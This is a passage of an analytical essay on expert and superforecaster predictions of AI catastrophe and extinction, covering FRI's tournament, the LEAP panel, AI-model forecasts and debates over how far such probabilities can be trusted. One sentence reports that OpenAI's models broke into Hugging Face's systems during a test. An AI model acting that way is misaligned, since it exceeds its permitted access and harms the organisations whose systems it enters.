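Two of the medians were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. (OpenAI reported in early 2026 that models had been trained on some SWE-Bench Verified problems, so that row is less reliable than the others.) The 2022 participants, by contrast, missed in the same direction on all four of FRI's AI questions. The later forecasters were predicting over a shorter period and had seen two years of rapid gains, so their success does not show that they could have predicted the 2025 results in 2022.

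In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute warned that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

### Short-range accuracy and fear of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to learn whether good short-range forecasters worry more or less about extinction. It ranked the participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions, split them into four equal groups and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero for every risk, and the institute could not distinguish any of them from chance.

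With about 160 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. The accuracy scores also combined questions on subjects as different as hydrogen prices and mathematics contests, so someone who foresaw the Olympiad result could still have a mediocre score. Karger had observed that the most and least worried participants gave similar answers to most short-range questions, and on those questions their accuracy would also be similar.

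### The four conditions for advanced AI

The tournament defined the arrival of "advanced AI" as the point when a single system met four conditions. As of late 2026, two of them look easy, and nobody seems to have run the test for the other two.

- **Answering questions across many fields.** The best models have scored around 90% on MMLU since 2024.
- **Solving programming problems at the level of a job interview.** Systems that can repair faults in real software, as in Epoch's table, are well past this level.
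- **Passing a two-hour Turing test.** In shorter experiments, judges have often mistaken language models for people. A two-hour test with judges trying to expose the machine is expensive, and no laboratory appears to have published one. Developers also train their assistants to say that they are AI, so somebody would have to prepare a system to pretend otherwise.
- **Learning Montezuma's Revenge from 100 hours of play.** At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames of this video game. Researchers commonly allow AI agents 200 million frames on games of this type. No widely known result meets the tighter limit.

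The video-game condition has become hard to judge. In 2022 the obvious candidate to meet it was a program that started with no knowledge of the game. A language model has probably been trained on several complete guides to Montezuma's Revenge, so reasonable judges could disagree about whether it had learned the game from 100 hours of play.

In 2025 FRI still listed the arrival date of the first advanced AI among the open questions it would follow to 2030. The median AI expert had put the chance of advanced AI before 2029 at 5%, so a system that met all four conditions in the next two years would surprise both camps.

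Newer forecasts define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the tournament, the dates were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. Comparing the two sets of dates doesn't show how much forecasters changed their minds, because the new definition is far more demanding than the tournament's four tests. However, superforecasters now give an earlier date than experts.

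The tournament's other measure, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is also still open. According to insider.gr, which summarises a Bloomberg column, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era. That does not settle the question, which depends on Bostrom's judgment.

### What forecasters said about AI catastrophe in 2026

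The best later comparison comes from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed the same kinds of people since June 2025. It includes more than 300 experts (computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe in almost the same words as the tournament did. insider.gr reports the medians for both superforecasters and experts.

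| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, LEAP 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts divided by superforecasters, 2022 | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Experts divided by superforecasters, 2026 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

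The two groups of superforecasters are fairly comparable, since FRI chose both for their records in earlier tournaments and asked them about the same event, though the tournament's participants had debated the question for months and LEAP's had answered a survey. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 hardly changed over nearly four years in which AI progress repeatedly exceeded superforecasters' expectations. The forecast for 2030 rose tenfold. Because the 2026 panel was forecasting four and a half years ahead instead of eight, the implied risk per year rose about eighteenfold, though from almost nothing.

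The expert rows do not support a similar comparison. The AI experts' figure fell from 12% to 5%, but the two groups were recruited differently. Many of the tournament's experts came from circles that treat existential risk as a leading priority, while LEAP draws on highly cited scientists, economists and industry staff. The smaller gap in 2026 is probably due more to whom FRI invited than to experts changing their minds.

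The same survey gives no median for extinction. If superforecasters still think 18% of AI catastrophes by 2100 would end in extinction and experts still think 25%, as in 2022, the LEAP medians would imply extinction risks of about 0.4% for superforecasters and 1.3% for experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% in the tournament. The LEAP figures are extrapolations, and nobody on the panel made either forecast.

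FRI also asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, compared with 1% and 5% by 2050. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave policymakers and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come early enough to make governments act.

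The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 in the rapid scenario. FRI calculated the share of that risk each respondent attributed to AI, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Respondents who attributed a high share to AI argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the familiar dangers were large enough by themselves.

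Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than experts for smaller AI disasters, reversing the order for larger ones. FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming that such an event happens by 2050, both camps gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies an overall probability of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Superforecasters therefore consider a serious accident likely but doubt that it would grow into the death of hundreds of millions.

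### Whether anyone asked the original participants again

A panel with new members cannot show how the 169 people who took part in 2022 have responded to events since. FRI hoped to run further tournaments, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, but it does not appear to have published a second round with the full group.

Some of the tournament's forecasters answered again soon afterwards, in the postmortem survey or as the 11 sceptics in the follow-up study, which FRI also describes in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both available by the time the sceptics began in April 2023, yet their median forecast hardly changed. But FRI had picked them partly for their low forecasts, so they aren't representative of the other superforecasters, let alone the AI experts.

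Some of LEAP's 60 superforecasters may also have been in the tournament, since few people have such forecasting records, but the published medians don't show how any individual's forecasts changed between the two projects. LEAP does track its own panel over time. In 2026 FRI repeated a question from the panel's opening survey for the first time, asking again how much AI will have affected society by 2040. If FRI also repeats its question on catastrophe, readers will be able to see whether the same people have changed their minds.

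### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys machine-learning researchers, ran another survey in December 2024. Hanania reports results from a survey that month, apparently this one. A quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, with some answering 100%.

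The difference between this 10% and the tournament's 3% doesn't show that AI researchers became three times as worried in two years, because the two numbers measure different things. Disempowerment, unlike the tournament's two thresholds, includes futures in which people survive but lose control. In AI Impacts' earlier surveys, the main version of the question also had no deadline, so respondents could include disasters in the 22nd century. They were also researchers answering a questionnaire, without months of debate or any payment for predicting other people's forecasts.

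The spread of answers within the survey is more informative than the gap between its median and the tournament's. The middle half of the researchers' estimates spanned a factor of 25 on a question about their own field, compared with a factor of eight between the tournament's camps.

Individual statements are even harder to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The columnist Tim Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Both estimates are far above LEAP's median of 2% for a much smaller catastrophe by 2050, but both men chose to speak, and neither was selected for his forecasting record.

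### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began asking AI systems the same sort of question. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. FRI repeats the exercise every week and publishes the median of the four forecasts.

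The outcome is again the death of at least 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians from 10 September alongside the LEAP experts' answers:

| | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
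| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts were higher than the experts' mainly because of AI. Subtracting the AI figure for 2050 from the total leaves about 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the experts.

In the summer of 2026, between the two sets of forecasts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The forecasting models could take this into account but the LEAP experts could not, so the difference between 2% and 6% may reflect the news, the forecasters or both.

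AIRO's medians are very close to those of the tournament's AI experts at all three dates. This only weakly confirms the experts' view, because the models' forecasts are not independent evidence. Models that search the web can find FRI's published results, and their training data probably included some of the same arguments.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 also varied widely, from 1.5% by Opus 5 to 7.5% by GPT-6 Astra. Since the median was 6%, the two middle forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was far below them. In a column of 23 September, Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, so the median may have dropped by more than a percentage point in under two weeks. With only four forecasts, a single model's new answer can move the median that much.

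FRI argues that such forecasts should be taken seriously because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting ability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes how much this means. On some of the questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it. Dominus corrected for the number of tests, because at the usual 5% threshold about 26 of 527 forecasters would appear to beat the price by luck alone. A system could score well on these questions by repeating the price, but no comparable market exists for a catastrophe in 2100.

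*AI forecasting in 2026* reports contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. The professionals won in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, though the 8.9-point win could have been chance. Those AI systems are much older than the four in AIRO, so the contests don't measure how good today's models are. The results do show that claims that AI matches human forecasters need testing on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Many earlier claims relied on questions that had already resolved, where a model may have seen the answer in its training data.

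AIRO also asks about losses far smaller than a tenth of humanity, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses, and that these might reveal something about the larger risks. FRI will be able to score some of those forecasts long before 2050, including the shortest, which look only six months ahead.

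## How far can the extinction probabilities be trusted?

It will be decades before anyone can score forecasts for 2100, and the questions that have already resolved are little help in telling who is right about extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% therefore have to be judged by how FRI obtained them. Critics have questioned whom it recruited, which numbers it showed them, how it worded its questions and how it rewarded answers about the distant future.

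### Whom FRI recruited

Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts were therefore probably worried about extinction before the tournament, and some may have chosen their field for that reason. FRI conceded in an appendix to its report that the experts who signed up were not representative of experts in their fields.

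A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected another selection effect, since busy scientists who agree to argue with strangers for months may be unusually open to odd ideas. The reader proposed giving all participants a personality test and adding a third group of university staff and doctoral students from unrelated subjects, who are about as busy as the experts. The reader guessed that the few who agreed to take part would also give high forecasts.

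FRI's 2026 panel, LEAP, gives a rough idea of how much recruitment matters. It recruited experts more widely than the tournament did, and their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.1 times the superforecasters', down from 5.6 times in the tournament. If recruitment caused the whole change, it would account for somewhat more than half of the original gap on a logarithmic scale. This is only a guess, because four years of news separate the two surveys. The remaining gap suggests that ties to effective altruism don't fully explain why the tournament's experts were more worried than its superforecasters.

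Broader surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. Only 17% of the people invited to a 2022 survey replied, and researchers who are worried about AI may be more likely to reply.

The way superforecasters are selected may also have made their median too low. They earn the label on short-range questions, where predicting no change usually scores well. This could favour people who doubt dramatic change, and their forecasts would be less accurate when such change does happen.

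Some participants doubted that FRI had chosen the superforecasters strictly. Besides the man who said FRI had wrongly counted him as one, another participant began to doubt the selection after seeing many baffling answers. A third remembered a teammate who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Answers like these have little effect on medians. The accuracy results are also evidence that the superforecasters were not an ordinary group, since they did about as well as the experts on the resolved questions, and the tournament's participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

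### Earlier estimates in the background material

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. One reader of Hadshar's account suspected that the AI experts had been afraid to stray far from the 5% that appeared four times in FRI's background material. The reader thought superforecasters resist anchoring better and would have noticed that most of the estimates came from people close to effective altruism, who might share a bias.

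A participant who had put the probability of extinction by AI at 22% thought the list had held forecasts down. He wrote that people may have taken Toby Ord's 10% and Joe Carlsmith's estimate as the "doomer" opinion and not wanted to look even crazier by going above it.

The forecasts fit neither account perfectly. Some participants did go far above 10%, since one in twenty of the non-zero forecasts that Grilo pooled was above 37%. The superforecasters' median was 13 times lower than the 5% they had seen repeated, so any upward pull on them was weak compared with their doubts. The AI experts' 3% is harder to interpret because it is close to the listed figures, but specialists on AI risk probably knew those figures already and may have agreed with them for good reasons.

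FRI gave the list of outside estimates to every participant, in line with the advice of Karger and colleagues. Giving it to a random half would have shown whether it affected the forecasts. Karger and colleagues also wanted forecasters to balance deference with scepticism, which is difficult when the outside estimates may all come from one circle of people.

### Percentages or odds

FRI also surveyed the public about the probability of human extinction, using two answer formats. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but when they answered in odds it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

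The odds version also came with examples of known probabilities, many of them tiny, so either the odds format or the examples could have caused the drop. Readers of the announcement disagreed about which did. One pointed out that people mainly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for elections and other events that could easily go either way. This reader thought that a 0.1% risk sounds low while "1 in a thousand" sounds high, and that somebody who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" will write very different numbers in the two formats.

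Another reader expected the examples to matter more than the answer format and offered to bet on it. The proposed test would swap the examples, so that people answering in percentages would see tiny probabilities, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and people answering in odds would see everyday ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance that a die lands on five. Adding these two groups to the original two would separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format.

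It is unclear whether the effect carries over to trained forecasters. An FRI employee, speaking personally, said the size of the drop had surprised the team. The employee guessed that the tournament's participants were less vulnerable, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

The first reader accepted this but replied that "less" could still be a lot. Suppose that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' forecasts a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten-thousandfold, both much smaller effects than the public's. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The gap between the two groups would nearly vanish, and both would consider extinction by AI very unlikely.

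The tournament contains some evidence against so large an effect. Superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were willing to give percentages far below 1% when they thought them right. They might still have given a different answer for 2100 if FRI had asked for odds.

In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues anticipated difficulties with small numbers. They recommended exercises in simulated worlds, where people could practise judging probabilities below 1% and learn to tell stable systems from those that can quickly get out of control. The tournament offered training in probabilistic reasoning, but its call for participants did not mention anything this specific. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by AI were all below 1%.

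### The independent evaluation

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two on FRI's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 29 July 2024 and *Evaluation 2* three days later. It then asked Claude 4.5, an AI model, to compare the evaluators' suggestions with the journal article that followed. *Deep Analysis*, which appears to be the result, carries a notice that nobody has verified it, so its account of the evaluators' views is provisional.

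According to that comparison, the evaluators asked whether the list of prior forecasts had anchored participants, whether FRI's definition of an expert was reasonable, whether dropout had biased the results, and how researchers should elicit forecasts of rare events. They criticised the lack of training and several of the statistics, saying that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly and that FRI had not estimated how much the forecasts depended on one another.

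FRI gave a 95% confidence interval for each median. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom, even though their individual forecasts differed by factors of thousands. The interval can be this narrow because it depends only on forecasts near the middle of the ranking. With 88 forecasts, it runs roughly from the 35th lowest to the 54th lowest, so dividing the 34 lowest forecasts by a million and multiplying the 34 highest by a million wouldn't change it. With 29 AI experts, it runs from about the 9th to the 21st.

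The interval therefore shows how much the median might change if FRI repeated the exercise with similar people. It doesn't reflect how unsure each forecaster was, or the chance that they all share a mistake. A thousand superforecasters would have produced a much narrower interval around 0.38%, but that number would be no more likely to be right.

*Deep Analysis* finds that FRI answered some of the suggestions. In the journal article, FRI adds a discussion of Delphi methods, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts over several rounds. It also concedes that letting participants see one another's forecasts and identities early may have been a mistake, because people find it harder to abandon a position they have taken in public. This is also a form of anchoring, to the forecaster's own earlier answer. The statistics stayed much the same. FRI's 2023 report had named better ways of eliciting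 low probabilities as a next step. The shorter journal article omits this, but in its abstract Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

### Forecasters who predicted others well

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who did best under reciprocal scoring, by predicting other people's answers most accurately, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the best-scoring fifth had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI before 2100, about a quarter of the whole group's 0.38%. Among AI experts the difference was larger:

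| Cause: AI | All superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-scoring fifth of AI experts | Best-scoring experts lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% | 67 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.08% | 14 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.24% | 12.5 |

In every row, the best-scoring AI experts gave forecasts closer to the typical superforecaster's than to the typical AI expert's. For extinction by 2100, the best scorers in the two groups differed by a factor of 2.7, while typical members differed by a factor of eight. If reciprocal scoring identifies good judges, these results are a reason to trust the lower forecasts, and perhaps forecasts even lower than 0.38%.

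The first of three problems with this is that the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts was five people, so their median is one person's answer.

Second, the superforecasters scored better than the experts overall, but their advantage came only from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what the experts would say. The superforecasters are a small social circle whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may just know one another's habits.

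The scoring rule may also have favoured low forecasters, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose one participant's own forecast is 0.01% and another's is 10%, and each predicts that both camps agree with them. The camps' true medians are 0.38% and 3%, so the first participant would score better if FRI used squared distance in percentage points, as in the 2022 proposal.

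- The first participant's errors are 0.37 and 2.99 points, which gives a penalty of 0.14 + 8.94, or about 9.
- The second participant's errors are 9.62 and 7 points, which gives a penalty of 92.5 + 49, or about 142.

Neither participant tried to understand anyone else. The first was proportionally much further from both medians, but the second's penalty is almost 16 times as large. If FRI scored the tournament this way, the scoring arithmetic would partly explain the low forecasts among the top scorers, regardless of who understood the risk best.

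The extinction probabilities would be easier to trust if people who predict others' forecasts well also predicted events well. Karger and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments for a high correlation between the two skills, but claim this only for questions that resolve soon. They proposed treating scores for predicting others' forecasts "warily" and giving them credit only where they demonstrably reduce noise, reduce bias or predict facts that researchers can check. They designed the method for matched teams of elite forecasters, and the tournament's two camps did not fit that description.

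The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later checked forecasters' accuracy, which offers an indirect test. If people who were good at predicting other people were less worried and also good at predicting events, then accurate forecasters should have been less worried too. FRI found that accurate forecasters were not less worried.

That result weakens the case for the low numbers only a little, because the expected relationship would have been weak anyway. If reciprocal scores correlated at 0.5 with accuracy and at −0.3 with forecasts of risk, and nothing else connected accuracy to those forecasts, the two would correlate at 0.5 × −0.3 = −0.15. FRI's check could easily have missed a correlation that weak.

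Other evidence about skilled forecasters is just as thin. A reader of FRI's announcement looked at the names Scott Alexander had singled out after his 2023 forecasting contest as likely to be genuinely good. Two of them, the Samotsvety team and the website Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. As the reader admitted, these are a few cases from overlapping communities, and the reader was relatively worried about AI and so might have been inclined to notice them.

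### A technical question or a geopolitical one

Whether to trust the superforecasters or the AI experts also depends on whether skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI. It may not, because AI has few precedents. A reader of Hadshar's account also argued that everyone grows up with news about elections and wars, so an intelligent outsider understands them passably, but until about 2022 hardly anyone outside the field was that familiar with AI.

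People often argue for trusting superforecasters by citing the claim that they beat American intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by about 30%. That result may be weak evidence of how superforecasters compare with specialists who answer questions in their own field. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market where people chose their own questions, so some may have been forecasting outside their expertise. Some experiments also suggest that people give secret information too much weight, so access to it could have made the analysts less accurate. FRI did compare superforecasters with specialists in the tournament, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

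The reader who thought superforecasters were the better judges of a struggle between AI and humanity would take an AI developer's predictions about AI seriously, but not the developer's claim that an AI could build all-powerful nanomachines within a month.

Judging whether an AI could make nanomachines or a deadly pathogen takes a third kind of knowledge, that of chemists and biologists. Neither AI experts nor superforecasters have any special authority on this question. The tournament included 12 specialists in biological risk, but the medians for AI experts don't include their forecasts.

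A reader could try to combine the groups' strengths by taking the AI experts' view of when AGI will arrive and the superforecasters' view of what follows. With the postmortem survey's figures, this gives a 0.2% chance of extinction, far closer to the superforecasters' overall forecast than to the AI experts'. But the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction after AGI mixes technical and political judgments, because it depends on whether AI systems would turn on people and whether people could stop them. Whether they would turn on people is a question about alignment, on which superforecasters have no track record.

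### Whether governments should use them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They reissued it in 2026 with a new preface because these probabilities had become more prominent in public debate and, in their view, no more rigorous.

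Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people shouldn't accept a probability without a justification. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They also argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, particularly when the restrictions burden some more than others. For example, to prevent a speculative danger, rules against releasing AI models openly would burden the people who build on those models. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

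The first is induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and two reasonable choices of records might give estimates that differ by 20%. Similar cases are harder to find in geopolitics, but Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro could be compared with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. People have proposed comparing extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

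The second is deduction from a reliable model. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the detective can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he knows the man is working through six plaster busts. Asteroid impacts are the only existential risk that allows something similar, since physics and past observations together give a usable rate, and there is no comparable theory for AI.

The tournament gives this argument some support. Superforecasters and experts roughly agreed about the risk of extinction from natural causes, for which such methods exist, but disagreed about the risk from AI, for which there are none.

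The third kind of justification is subjective judgment, which is what the tournament's probabilities rest on. The credibility of such a judgment can come only from the person who makes it. Superforecasters have a record on events a year or two away. Karger and colleagues expected the most useful people in a tournament on existential risk to be those who revise short-range forecasts well rather than "long-view visionaries", and they argued that the exercise would be worthwhile even if it improved judgment only one to five years ahead. Neither claim shows that the 0.38% forecast for 2100 is reliable.

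Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They do not object to using these forecasts in research or to inform private decisions, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

One difficulty for their position is that a government can't avoid taking a view on the risk. Suppose a law would halve the risk of extinction by AI this century. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 15 million lives if the risk is 0.38% and 120 million if it is 3%. A government that rejects the law because of its cost is in effect assuming that the risk is below some number, even if no one states it. If the law would be worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, officials can support it without knowing which camp is right.

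This defence works only if the true risk is probably in or near the range between the two camps' estimates. When the public answered in odds, its median was 1 in 15 million. At that risk, the same law would save an expected 270 lives, and many governments would have better uses for the money. The wording experiment is therefore the strongest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, although their argument about past cases and models doesn't rely on it. Until someone repeats the experiment with superforecasters and AI experts, nobody will know how much of their 0.38% and 3% estimates comes from the format of the question.

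In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger says that the experts and the accurate forecasters might both be wrong. He still values the forecasts as a common reference, because he thinks disagreements about such a complicated subject are much harder to discuss without one.

This use requires only that people state their probabilities honestly and define the event in the same way, not that the probabilities be accurate, so most of the objections above don't undermine it. But people usually end up repeating the numbers outside the discussion they came from. As a reader of FRI's announcement complained, people often cite the median AI expert's estimate as a reason to take the risk seriously, without mentioning that a different question format might have produced one chance in 50,000. Karger's argument is a good reason to publish the forecasts with the reasoning behind them,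 but it doesn't entitle a government to justify a law by citing 3%, or the lack of one by citing 0.38%.
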